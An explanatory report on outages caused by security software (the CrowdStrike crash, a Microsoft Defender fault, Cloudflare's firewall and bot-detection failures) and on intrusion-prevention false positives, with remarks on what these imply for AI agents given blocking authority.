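The most detailed measurement of harm covers hospitals in the United States. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used a system they had set up to watch hospitals from outside for ransomware attacks. It covered hospitals that use Epic's patient-record software.

The system probed the hospitals' internet addresses in rounds of three hours and counted how many replied. It flagged a hospital when the count moved at least two standard deviations from its level over the previous two weeks. In separate rounds of two and a half hours, it tested the interfaces that let other programs request patient records.

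Immediately after the update, the system detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). The address scans alone flagged 460 of them, the record interfaces alone flagged 206, and both methods flagged the other 93.

Four of the researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 disrupted services did, partly by visiting the web pages. They judged that 239 were directly relevant to patients, such as fetal monitoring systems, medical images and staff access to health records. They put 631 in a category for services that were irrelevant to patient care or that they could not identify, which included donation pages and software still in testing.

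Most of the disruptions that the address scans found ended within six hours, and about eight per cent lasted more than 48 hours.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The company objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows or had CrowdStrike installed. The objection is fair for any single hospital in the count, because a scan shows only that an address has stopped replying, and an unrelated fault would have the same effect.

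The evidence for a common cause is strongest for the record interfaces. The researchers counted 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 a day afterwards. The CrowdStrike crash is the obvious candidate to explain the increase.

The address scans are less convincing. If the number of replies varied along a normal curve, about two per cent of hospitals would fall two standard deviations below their usual level by chance in any one round. That is around 50 hospitals. Tully and colleagues do not report how many fell that far on an ordinary day. But the scans could also miss computers behind firewalls and services that run in the cloud, so the true number of affected hospitals could be higher than 759.

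The study had no clinical results from that day and did not measure whether any patient came to harm. It notes that research links sudden losses of hospital systems with a higher risk of error.

### Flights and money

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, according to press coverage that Tully and colleagues cite. United Airlines was still warning of delays a day later, GeekWire reported.

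Loss estimates are rougher still. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, gives losses of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care. The two figures may overlap, since the Fortune 500 includes large health companies. The Fortune 500 range is wide, probably because it depends heavily on assumptions about lost business. Some customers went to court, including Delta Air Lines, which sued CrowdStrike in October 2024.

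### Why human approval would not have helped

Requiring a person to approve the sensor's actions would not have prevented the crash, because the software failed while comparing a pipe with a pattern, before it had a result to approve or reject. Customers can set the sensor to report threats without blocking them, but it still has to read the rules, so even computers with the most cautious settings would presumably have crashed.

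The crash is therefore much better evidence about the risks of privileged access and rapid distribution than about whether to trust a machine's judgement on what to cut off. One bad memory read stopped a whole computer, and the file reached millions of computers in little more than an hour. An AI agent could have both weaknesses even if its judgement were excellent.

### CrowdStrike's fixes

CrowdStrike listed six weaknesses in its analysis of 6 August 2024 and described a fix for each:

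| Weakness | Fix | Timing given by CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | Check the numbers each time the company builds the sensor | In use from 27 July |
| The Content Interpreter did not check the length of the list before reading | Refuse to read past the end | Written on 25 July, due to reach all affected versions by 9 August |
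| Tests used wildcards in field 21 | Test every field of every form with a specific pattern | Done for existing forms |
| The Content Validator assumed 21 values | Reject rules that use more values than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Only the first rule for each form got a full test | Test every new rule before release | In place |
| New rules went to all sensors at once | Release in stages and let customers choose when and where | In place |

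Checking the number of fields would have caught the mismatch before version 7.11 left the company. Checking the length of the list is a more general protection because it works even after earlier mistakes, but it covers only the code that now has it, and a kernel driver can have other flaws. A staged release would have limited the crash to a small number of computers.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code, and started a separate independent review of how it develops and releases software.

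### Defender's crash in August 2026

Two years later, Microsoft's antivirus had a similar error with much milder results. On 18 August 2026, Defender began to crash during scans. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender va in crash durante le scansioni* (2026) reported that MsMpEng.exe, Defender's main process, had tried to use memory in a way that Windows does not permit. CrowdStrike's driver had also made an invalid memory access, but MsMpEng.exe runs in user mode, so Windows closed only that program and kept running.

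Microsoft Defender's quick and full scans failed after a few seconds, according to Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?*, and a scan that runs outside Windows stopped at around 90 per cent. Users traced the problem to five versions of Defender's detection content, from 1.457.222.0 to 1.457.230.0, combined with particular versions of the program. Some computers received two faulty versions in quick succession. The computers were still running, so they could download the fix, version 1.457.236.0, in the usual way.

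The cause was unclear at first, and Microsoft had not commented when Windows Central published its account on 19 August. One theory was that the fault came from a hurried attempt to protect Defender against ShieldBreak, a newly published method of attacking it. Microsoft later confirmed the fix, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved*.

Defender could not protect a computer while its main process was down. The process sometimes came back on its own, but some users had to restart it. Administrators at first reasonably suspected an infection, since malware often tries to disable antivirus software. Some people reinstalled Windows, which caused them more trouble than the fault itself.

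User mode was probably only one reason for the milder outcome. Most of the reported Defender crashes happened when someone started a scan, while CrowdStrike's sensor crashed in response to ordinary activity in Windows. If Defender had failed on ordinary activity, it might have crashed repeatedly and left computers without protection for hours, though they could still have downloaded the correction.

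### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss how to make such crashes less likely. That November it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make Windows computers harder to crash and easier to repair. Microsoft also said that security vendors would have to release all their updates gradually and monitor the results. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that the private preview of the company's platform for security products would start that July.

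Microsoft made the platform generally available in Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). CrowdStrike is among the companies that worked on it.

IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that, on this platform, Windows monitors certain events and reports them to the security product, which runs in user mode. The product applies its own rules and can request that Windows block the activity. The first version covers files, processes, the registry and the Windows component that manages access to system resources. Windows can also recover if a product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

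If Channel File 291 had arrived on a sensor built this way, the bad read would have crashed the sensor but not Windows. The sensor might have crashed again each time it restarted, leaving millions of computers with less protection for a while. But the computers would have stayed online, and CrowdStrike could have sent them the correction within hours.

The better reason to move the code out of the kernel is that doing so limits the damage from bugs nobody has found yet. Opponents of a full move can point out that CrowdStrike removed this flaw without moving any code, by checking the length of a list, but that fix only deals with a known bug.

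The antivirus vendor ESET supported changes that measurably improved stability, but only if they did not weaken security, slow computers down or limit customers' choice of product. In its statement in Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), it insisted that kernel access remain an option so vendors could keep finding new ways to detect attacks. A product on Microsoft's platform can act only on the events Windows passes to it. If attackers find a technique the platform does not cover, the vendor must wait for Microsoft, its competitor, to add coverage.

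Speed is another difficulty, because to block a harmful action, Windows has to pause it and wait for a decision from a program outside the kernel. A busy computer may do this thousands of times a minute. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, wrote in March 2026 that the companies involved seemed to recognise how hard it would be to rebuild these connections.

The platform could also create a new shared weakness, because a flaw in Microsoft's common component could affect the customers of every vendor that uses it, whereas each vendor's driver can now crash only its own customers' computers. Microsoft can test one component more thoroughly than customers can test a dozen drivers, so the change may well be worthwhile.

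For now, most of the benefit depends on the vendors. Microsoft has published a schedule that covers eight of them, but no company has to give up its kernel driver when the new platform becomes generally available. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes that possible, and that much work remained before a strong security product could do without a driver. A product that uses the new platform for some functions and keeps a driver for others can still crash Windows if the driver fails.

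## Cloudflare's firewall and bot-detection outages

A fault at Cloudflare can make a website unreachable while the customer's own servers work normally, whereas the CrowdStrike crash stopped the computers that ran the company's sensor. Cloudflare estimates that about 20 per cent of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

Faults in Cloudflare's firewall or bot-detection system caused three large outages, on 2 July 2019, 18 November 2025 and 5 December 2025. Each followed a routine change that was not meant to block any visitors.

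### How a request passes through Cloudflare

When someone opens a website that uses Cloudflare, the request goes to one of Cloudflare's data centres. Software there ends the encrypted connection, then hands the request to the core proxy, which staff call FL, for "Frontline". If the request gets through, a program called Pingora looks for a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the customer's server. Cloudflare (2025) describes this route in its account of the November outage.

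Cloudflare's security checks run as modules inside its core proxy. One applies firewall rules, and another filters out floods of traffic that attackers send to overwhelm a site. A third, Bot Management, scores each request by how likely it is that a program sent it. Customers can write rules that use this score, for instance to block probable bots.

The request waits while the modules run. If a module fails and the code doesn't handle the failure, the proxy returns an error page and the request never reaches the customer's server.

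A system called Quicksilver sends new settings and firewall rules to all of Cloudflare's servers. In 2019, 99 per cent of changes reached every machine within about 2.3 seconds. New versions of the software could take days, because they went first to a data centre that only Cloudflare's employees used, then to one that handled some non-paying customers, then to three test locations around the world, and finally to everyone. By design, firewall rules skipped these stages so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new attacks.

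### The regular expression of July 2019

Graham-Cumming (2019), Cloudflare's chief technology officer at the time, explained the first outage in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*. An engineer had written a firewall rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it. The rule used a regular expression, the notation for text patterns that CrowdStrike also uses. Part of the expression amounted to this:

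`.*.*=.*`

Each `.*` matches any text of any length, so the pattern matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. The second `.*` is redundant, but it makes the pattern very slow to check.

Cloudflare's matching software worked by trial and error. Each "anything" first takes as much text as it can. If the rest of the pattern then fails, the software goes back, gives up a character and tries again, which programmers call backtracking. For the three-character text x=x, it tries six ways of dividing the text before it finds the equals sign where the pattern needs it:

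| Attempt | First "anything" takes | Second "anything" takes | Next character | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x=x | nothing | none left | No |
| 2 | x= | x | none left | No |
| 3 | x= | nothing | x | No |
| 4 | x | =x | none left | No |
| 5 | x | = | x | No |
| 6 | x | nothing | = | Yes |

Each attempt involves several smaller steps, and Graham-Cumming counted 23 in total. The text x=xx takes 33 steps, x=xxx takes 45, and a version with 20 x's after the equals sign takes 555. All four counts fit a simple formula, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign:

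steps = n² + 7n + 15

Doubling a long text therefore roughly quadruples the work. If the formula holds for longer texts, checking one request containing 10,000 x's against one pattern would take about 100 million steps.

Text that doesn't match can take even more steps, because the software has to try every way of dividing it before giving up. A string of twenty x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps. This slowness matters a great deal for a firewall, which spends most of its time on harmless requests that its patterns should not match.

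Ken Thompson described a method in 1968 that avoids the problem. The software tracks every position it could have reached in the pattern and reads each character only once, so twice the text takes about twice the time. Cloudflare's firewall used an older kind of matching software with no such guarantee.

### Why test mode did not help

Cloudflare released the rule in "simulate" mode, which tests a rule on real traffic without blocking anything, so that engineers can see how often it would be wrong. The servers still had to run the rule's pattern on live requests, and this overloaded them. CrowdStrike's report-only setting had the same weakness.

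*Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about the outage, points out that simulated rules ran on the same machines as live ones. The post adds that realistic trials are valuable because engineers can rarely predict a rule's effects by reading it, but that a trial on live systems is a change with its own risks. Sending a copy of the traffic to separate machines would probably have exposed the fault harmlessly, but it would have required extra equipment.

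The earlier automated tests sent the firewall a large collection of requests to check that it blocked attacks and let ordinary traffic through, but they did not measure processor use. The tests took no longer than usual, presumably because none of the requests caused heavy backtracking. A safeguard against patterns that caused excessive processing might have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

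This rule was not urgent, but Cloudflare's procedure allowed even non-urgent changes to its managed firewall rules to go worldwide at once. The company had handled 476 changes to those rules in the previous 60 days.

### Twenty-seven minutes in 2019

Cloudflare deployed the rule at 13:42 UTC, and the first alert came three minutes later. Processors handling web traffic ran at nearly 100 per cent across the network, and visitors saw error pages. A colleague told Graham-Cumming that Cloudflare had lost 80 per cent of its traffic.

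Staff at first wondered whether they were facing a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall, and two minutes later they proposed switching it off everywhere with a "global terminate" control. Reaching the control took another five minutes because staff normally logged in through Access, Cloudflare's own login product, which was also down. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. Some later discovered that a security feature had cancelled their credentials because they did not use the control panel often enough.

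Traffic recovered by 14:09, but Cloudflare left its web application firewall off until 14:52 while engineers confirmed the cause and tested the repair in one city. The company's other protections kept running. Reversing the rule as planned would have been slower because it required two complete builds of the firewall.

Cloudflare restored the missing safeguard, inspected all 3,868 managed rules and planned to move to matching software with guaranteed running times. It also promised to release firewall rules in stages except during active attacks. Graham-Cumming wrote that the company believed such an outage would never recur. In 2025, however, Cloudflare was still sending other security data and settings to its whole network at once.

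### The bot-detection file of November 2025

Bot Management scores each request with a machine-learning model that uses about 60 traits of the request, called features. Every five minutes, a program generated a new list of features from a database and published it to all of Cloudflare's servers so that the model could keep up with new bots.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of work to make it more secure and reliable. The change let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables as well as the main ones. The program that built the feature list looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now received duplicates in addition to the usual set of columns.

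The core proxy reserved memory for the features in advance and accepted at most 200, which the new list exceeded. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but the model used 60 features, and twice that is only 120. Either the file more than tripled, or it had already held more entries than the model used. Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.

Cloudflare was moving customers from its old proxy to a new one at the time, and the two failed differently. The new proxy detected that the list was too long, but its code used a shortcut that stops the program when an error occurs, so visitors to sites on that proxy got error pages. The old proxy kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score marks a request as probably automated, so customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people. Customers on the old proxy who didn't use the score in their rules noticed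 nothing.

The zeros were in some ways more insidious than the error pages. They looked like confident results rather than signs of a failure, so the customers' blocking rules acted on them as designed. An AI agent that reads the output of other security tools could also act on a false result if a broken tool reports a number instead of an error.

### A suspected attack and a slow diagnosis

Cloudflare's staff initially suspected an attack, partly because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the permission change was reaching the database gradually, so each new list was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate systems, also went down at the same time by coincidence, and Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, had recently carried out a series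 of very large attacks.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test caught the problem three minutes later. Staff then spent about an hour and a half investigating Workers KV, a storage service whose errors were a symptom of the proxy's failure. At 13:05 they moved Workers KV and Access onto the old proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was to blame. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and six minutes later an earlier, correct file was in use worldwide. Most services then recovered, and the rest were back by 17:06.

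The main outage therefore lasted about three hours, and full recovery took more than five and a half. Cloudflare later gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the lower figure. It did not publish the percentage of traffic lost, but it said that most core traffic had stopped flowing and called the outage its worst since 2019.

Cloudflare's dependence on its own products slowed repairs again. The login page of its dashboard uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that tells people from bots. Turnstile was down, so customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings. When service returned, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard a second time. Cloudflare's error-reporting systems also used so much processing power that they slowed the responses that did get through.

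### The kill switch of December 2025

The outage of 5 December began with a change to protect customers' sites from a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall could read up to 128 KB of a request's body, and engineers were raising that limit to 1 MB so the firewall could inspect larger requests to vulnerable sites. Staff then switched off an internal testing tool across the whole network at once.

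They did this with a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a malfunctioning firewall rule. Cloudflare had used it in several past incidents, and staff followed the written procedure. But the testing tool depended on an unusual type of rule, with the action "execute", that runs another set of rules instead of blocking or logging a request. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of this type.

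The failure took only a few steps:

1. The proxy skipped the "execute" rule, as the kill switch required.
2. It then collected the results of all the rules, and the code assumed that every "execute" rule had left a record of its results.
3. The skipped rule had left no record, so the code tried to read something that did not exist and stopped with an error.
4. The visitor received an error page.

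The outage affected only customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. They accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic. The change began at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. In a later post, Cloudflare said that in both 2025 outages its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed.

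Cloudflare pointed out that the new proxy, written in the programming language Rust, did not have the December bug, and that languages like Rust prevent such errors. In November, though, the new proxy was the one that returned error pages. Rust requires programmers to handle possible errors, but they can do so by making the program stop.

| | 2 July 2019 | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
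| Change | Firewall rule in test mode | Database permissions | Kill switch on a testing tool |
| Fault | Pattern exhausted the processors | Feature file exceeded its limit | Code expected results from a skipped rule |
| Traffic affected | About 80% lost | Most core traffic, no percentage published | Customers with about 28% of HTTP traffic |
| Duration | 27 minutes | About 3 hours, full recovery after 5½ | 25 minutes |
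| Obstacles to repair | Login product down, expired credentials, unfamiliar bypass | Suspected attack, intermittent faults, login failures | Security controls on staff access |

Human approval did little to prevent these outages. Colleagues had reviewed the 2019 rule, and staff chose to use the kill switch in December. Reviewers could see the purpose of each change, and both decisions were reasonable on that basis. The harm came from how the software carried out the changes, which only a trial on a small part of the network was likely to show.

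### Code Orange: Fail Small

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a repair programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over other work. The company planned to finish by the end of March 2026 and announced on 1 May that it had finished. Its main aims were to release configuration gradually, make software fail less harmfully, and give staff access to their tools during an outage.

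The central piece is a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it to a growing share of the network while monitoring health measures such as error rates. If those worsen, it reverses the change automatically. Teams can use it for a data file like November's or a setting like December's. Cloudflare already released software this way, but before Snapstone, each team had to do separate work to apply the method to configuration.

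Cloudflare says only that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. An emergency route probably has to remain, as Surfing Complexity argued after the 2019 outage, because some attacks move too fast for a gradual release. It is still unclear who decides what counts as an emergency. The December change, turning off the testing tool, was part of an urgent defence but wasn't urgent itself.

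Under the second change, Cloudflare's systems should now fail stale where possible after an error. If they have no usable old file, each product fails open or closed, whichever does less harm. Bot Management lets traffic through in that case.

Failing stale would almost certainly have made the November outage minor, because the old feature file was only minutes out of date. It wouldn't have helped in 2019, when the rule was valid and produced no error to trigger a fallback. That rule kept the servers too busy, and preventing this requires a limit on how long a rule may run. In December the setting was also valid, and the error came from old code that processed it, so the more useful protection is a gradual release that stops when error pages increase.

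Cloudflare also began running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Updates to Workers, its system for running customers' programs, now go to free customers first, so those customers bear more of the risk of new releases. A bad update should break only a small share of their traffic before the system reverses it.

Cloudflare set up alternative emergency login routes for 18 important services. Only a handful of people could use the old routes, which gave them few tools. More than 200 staff practised with the new ones in a drill on 7 April 2026. Regular drills matter more here than the new routes, because the company had made a note to practise its bypass after the 2019 outage, yet six years later staff still could not reach their tools quickly enough.

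Cloudflare wrote its engineering standards into mandatory rules called the Codex. One bans the Rust shortcut behind the November failure, except in tests and build scripts. Another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. AI agents review proposed code against these rules, and a person does an extra review if the agents find a possible violation.

Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both 2025 outages before the code went live. The claim is convincing for November, because software can easily search for a banned shortcut. It is less convincing for December, because the faulty line had been there for years. To catch it, the rule would have had to exist when somebody wrote the line, or the AI reviewers would have had to find it in old code that nobody was changing.

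### What failing open costs

The harm from failing open depends on the product. An hour without bot scores lets in programs that copy content or try stolen passwords, which most sites can survive. Access, however, controls who can enter a company's internal systems. During the November outage, it turned away people who tried to log in, which was inconvenient but much less harmful than letting everyone in would have been.

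Whether a firewall should fail open or closed is harder to decide. On 5 December the old proxy in effect failed closed, and affected sites were unreachable for 25 minutes. If it had failed open, visitors could have used those sites, but so could attackers who knew how to exploit the React flaw. The flaw had been disclosed that week, and many owners would not yet have repaired their sites. For a shop, 25 minutes of lost sales may cost less than a break-in that takes weeks to clean up.

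Whether a firewall should fail open also depends on what caused the failure. Failing open helps an attacker who can break the firewall, but a bad file from Cloudflare doesn't let anyone break it at will, so failing open is safer in that case. A sensible design could therefore block a request if it alone causes an error, and let traffic through if every request causes one.

*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company owned by Cisco, found that some organisations redirected visitors straight to their own servers during the November outage. The first did so at about 11:48 UTC, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and returned to Cloudflare the next day. Others could not switch because they could not reach Cloudflare's control panel or because Cloudflare also ran the system that directs visitors to their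 sites.

Sites that bypassed Cloudflare lost its filtering. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites had done so for about eight hours. He warned that some developers might have neglected common weaknesses because Cloudflare's firewall stopped the attacks. One company he worked with saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still trying to identify the attacks in it. Krebs on Security reported no confirmed break-in, so harm from the exposure is plausible but unmeasured.

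In October 2026 some organisations made the opposite choice. Researchers had found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, and details leaked before a fix was ready. Germany's federal cybersecurity office advised owners to consider disconnecting servers they could not update quickly. Several German states, municipalities, universities and hospitals took sites offline rather than leave them exposed, according to finanzen.at's *Aktien von Cloudlare, CrowdStrike und Palo Alto springen an* (2026).

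### An outage during the repairs

On 20 February 2026, an improvement made as part of Code Orange caused an outage. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their internet addresses to other networks so that those networks know where to send traffic. Staff removed these addresses by hand when customers asked, a risky step that Cloudflare wanted to automate.

Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain the failure in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. A task requested a list of address ranges awaiting deletion, but it sent that condition without a value. The server ignored the empty condition and returned every range, and the task began deleting them all, along with their settings.

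The task ran from 17:56 UTC until an engineer stopped it at 18:46, and withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 ranges that customers had brought to Cloudflare. At that pace, it would have removed them all in a little over three hours. Full recovery took until 23:03, mainly because the task had also deleted settings for about 300 ranges, which engineers had to restore themselves.

The damage was limited because the task worked through the ranges gradually and a person noticed in time. The automatic health checks that Cloudflare had promised under Code Orange were not yet in place for this system. Cloudflare's tests had covered the process a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own. Hochstein (2026) noted in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that engineers had been automating a dangerous manual operation to reduce risk when they ran into an undiscovered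 bug in the automation.

Cloudflare's planned remedy is a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. This is one of the more useful ideas from these outages for AI agents with authority to respond to threats. A cap on how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour would limit the damage even from a mistake nobody had foreseen.

### The record since May 2026

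Nearly all the evidence that the repairs work comes from Cloudflare. Its staff know the systems best and have published unusually detailed accounts of how those systems failed, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that it has fixed the problems. No outside group appears to have tested Snapstone or the new failure modes.

By late October 2026, Cloudflare had published no account of a major outage of its own after February's. That is mildly encouraging, but the company chooses which incidents to write about. Others have reported smaller problems:

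- Between 31 May and 3 June 2026, and again on 5 June, visitors could not connect to some sites because of an unsupported arrangement of certificates from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority. The second fault lasted about ten hours, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026).
- On 6 June a hardware failure in Dallas caused errors for 20 minutes. Cloudflare's other data centres took over most of the traffic.
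- On 12 June Exame's *O que é a Cloudflare?* (2026) reported slow connections and errors worldwide, but gave no cause.
- On 26 November a fault kept some customers out of the dashboard for just over half an hour, while websites and their protection kept working, according to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*.

The certificate fault is the most awkward for Cloudflare because a similar problem occurred within days of the repair. Published reports don't show whether a gradual release should have caught it. The Dallas failure is little help in judging Code Orange, which dealt mainly with bad changes rather than broken hardware.

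Outage trackers can mislead. *Cloudflare Outage History*, a page by the commercial service Pingoru, counts 90 incidents in April 2026 and 92 in September. The incidents come from Cloudflare's status page and most are minor, so a company that diligently reports small faults will look worse than one that hides them. User reports can mislead too. IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) reports that many people complained on 3 September that Cloudflare was down, and that the company replied that its services were operating normally.

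Seven months without another global failure is also weak evidence that the repairs worked, because Cloudflare would probably have gone that long without one anyway. By Cloudflare's account, more than six years passed between the 2019 outage and the next one that stopped most of its core traffic.

A better test came in October 2026, when Cloudflare again had to release an emergency defence, this time for websites vulnerable to flaws in PHP. It switched on new firewall rules by default on 21 October, almost 11 hours before the PHP developers announced their fix, according to Xataka's *PHP ha sido la brecha, Cloudflare ha sido el escudo*. The rules covered both free and paying customers and inspected servers' replies as well as visitors' requests. Xataka reports no outage from the release. However, Cloudflare had been developing the rules with the PHP Foundation and others since early October,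 so its engineers had more time to prepare than they would after a surprise disclosure.

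## Intrusion prevention that blocks legitimate traffic

Cloudflare's outages happened because its filtering system broke, but an intrusion prevention system can also cut people off while working as designed, by misclassifying their traffic as an attack. Each error usually affects few people, but errors are hard to avoid because most networks carry far more legitimate traffic than attack traffic.

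### From packets to a block

Data crosses a network in small pieces called packets, which can arrive out of order. If a signature matches the file name "freepics.exe" and one packet ends in "free" while the next begins with "pics.exe", neither packet matches on its own. An intrusion prevention system therefore puts each connection's packets back in order and searches the combined text. The *Network IPS Tuning Guide* (2015) from Palo Alto Networks, which sells such systems, describes this as matching that takes account of arrival order.

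In that text, NIST describes three ways to recognise an attack. Signature detection looks for patterns that match known threats. Anomaly detection learns over days or weeks what is normal on a network, and reacts when activity moves too far from it. If web browsing normally uses 13 per cent of a company's internet connection, for example, a jump well beyond that would count as suspicious. The third method compares each connection with the rules for its type, so it might flag a 1,000-character username where the limit is 20.

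The system can then act in several ways, which differ in how many people a mistake affects:

| Action | What a legitimate user notices | Who else a mistake affects |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the packets | The program hangs, then gives up | Usually nobody |
| Reset the connection, telling both ends to close it | An immediate error | Usually nobody |
| Limit a type of traffic to a share of the bandwidth | Slow service | Everyone using that type of traffic |
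| Block the sender's address | Nothing on that network responds | Everyone who shares the address |

Blocking an address is the riskiest response because, as NIST notes, addresses are often misleading about who is at each end of a connection. An office, hotel or mobile network may put hundreds of people behind one address, so a block triggered by one laptop can cut off all of them. Attackers can also forge the sender's address on some kinds of traffic, so they could get a supplier blocked by sending hostile-looking packets that appear to come from it.

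A system that works from a copy of the traffic can raise alerts, and it can try to stop an attack by sending reset messages to both ends, but these often arrive too late. An inline system stops attacks more reliably because the traffic has to pass through it. This also means it can disrupt a network without flagging anything as malicious, by dropping or delaying packets when it receives more traffic than it can handle. NIST advised buying systems that respond to overload by letting some traffic through without full analysis or by dropping low-priority traffic first.

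### How often a block is wrong

Three numbers determine the precision of a system that blocks traffic:

- m, the share of sessions that are malicious
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of malicious sessions that the system blocks
- f, the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate sessions that it blocks

Out of N sessions, the system makes this many correct and wrong blocks:

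correct blocks = N × m × d

wrong blocks = N × (1 − m) × f

Dividing the correct blocks by all blocks gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (d × m) ÷ (d × m + f × (1 − m))

Suppose a network handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its intrusion prevention system blocks 99 per cent of attacks and only 0.1 per cent of legitimate sessions. Each day it stops 99 attacks but also blocks about 1,000 legitimate sessions, so its precision, the share of blocked sessions that are attacks, is about 9 per cent.

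Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same formula to show that false alarms limit how useful a detector can be. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing it looks for is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

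The network with a million sessions shows the same pattern:

| False-positive rate | Attacks blocked | Legitimate sessions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Improving detection hardly helps. Even if the system caught all 100 attacks at the first false-positive rate, only 9 per cent of its blocks would be correct. When attacks are rare, about half of all blocks are wrong if the false-positive rate equals detected attacks as a share of all traffic.

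The same equipment can therefore perform very differently in two places. If 1 per cent of sessions were attacks, the system in the first row would have a precision of 91 per cent. NIST notes that organisations often place inline systems behind a firewall to reduce the traffic those systems must process. This probably lowers their precision, because the firewall removes many of the obvious attacks but lets the legitimate traffic through.

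Blocking can be a good choice even when precision is low. At 9 per cent precision, the network loses about ten legitimate sessions for each attack it stops. That is a good trade if the attacks could spread ransomware and the lost sessions are web pages that people can reload, but not if the lost sessions carry test results to a hospital ward.

The formula also does not account for how unevenly mistakes are distributed. A signature that matches something in a payroll program's normal traffic will match it every time, so the 0.1 per cent of sessions that the system blocks could include every session of the payroll program. That would be an outage for the people who depend on it.

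A false-positive rate also means little unless the vendor states what it counts. At a rate of one in a million packets, the system blocks about one session in 1,000 if each session has 1,000 packets and a single false match ends the session, as the first row of the table shows.

### Why legitimate traffic matches

Signature writers have to decide how general to make each signature. In NIST's example, a signature for an email attachment named "freepics.exe" misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe". A signature for any attachment whose name starts with "freepics" catches both, but also blocks legitimate files such as holiday photographs. Buyers therefore learn little from a high detection rate unless they also know how often the product blocks legitimate traffic.

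Intrusion prevention systems are more likely to block legitimate traffic when a network carries many kinds of software. NIST gives the example of an organisation whose staff use 50 types and versions of browser to reach 10 types and versions of web server. Each of the 500 combinations may communicate slightly differently. Software makers also break the standards or add features of their own, so a system that compares traffic with the standards can flag a program that works properly.

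Anomaly detection handles rare but normal events poorly. If a company transfers large files for maintenance once a month and the system learned what was normal during the other three weeks, the transfer will look like an attack. NIST adds that analysts often cannot easily tell why such a system raised an alert, so they may also struggle to show that the alert was wrong.

Laboratory tests can make a system look better than it is. Axelsson reviewed published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his hypothetical site, although a few came close to what it needed. In a large test for the US military's research agency, the attacks changed between the training data and the test data, but he suspected that the harmless background traffic did not, which would favour detectors that define normal activity too narrowly. These systems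 date from the 1990s, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products, but a buyer should still ask whether a vendor tested with traffic like the buyer's own.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, re-examined Axelsson's argument and asked researchers to study false positives as closely as they study successful detections. For a system that blocks traffic, this would mean finding out which programs it stopped and for how long, details that a single percentage can't show.

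### Testing rules before they block anything

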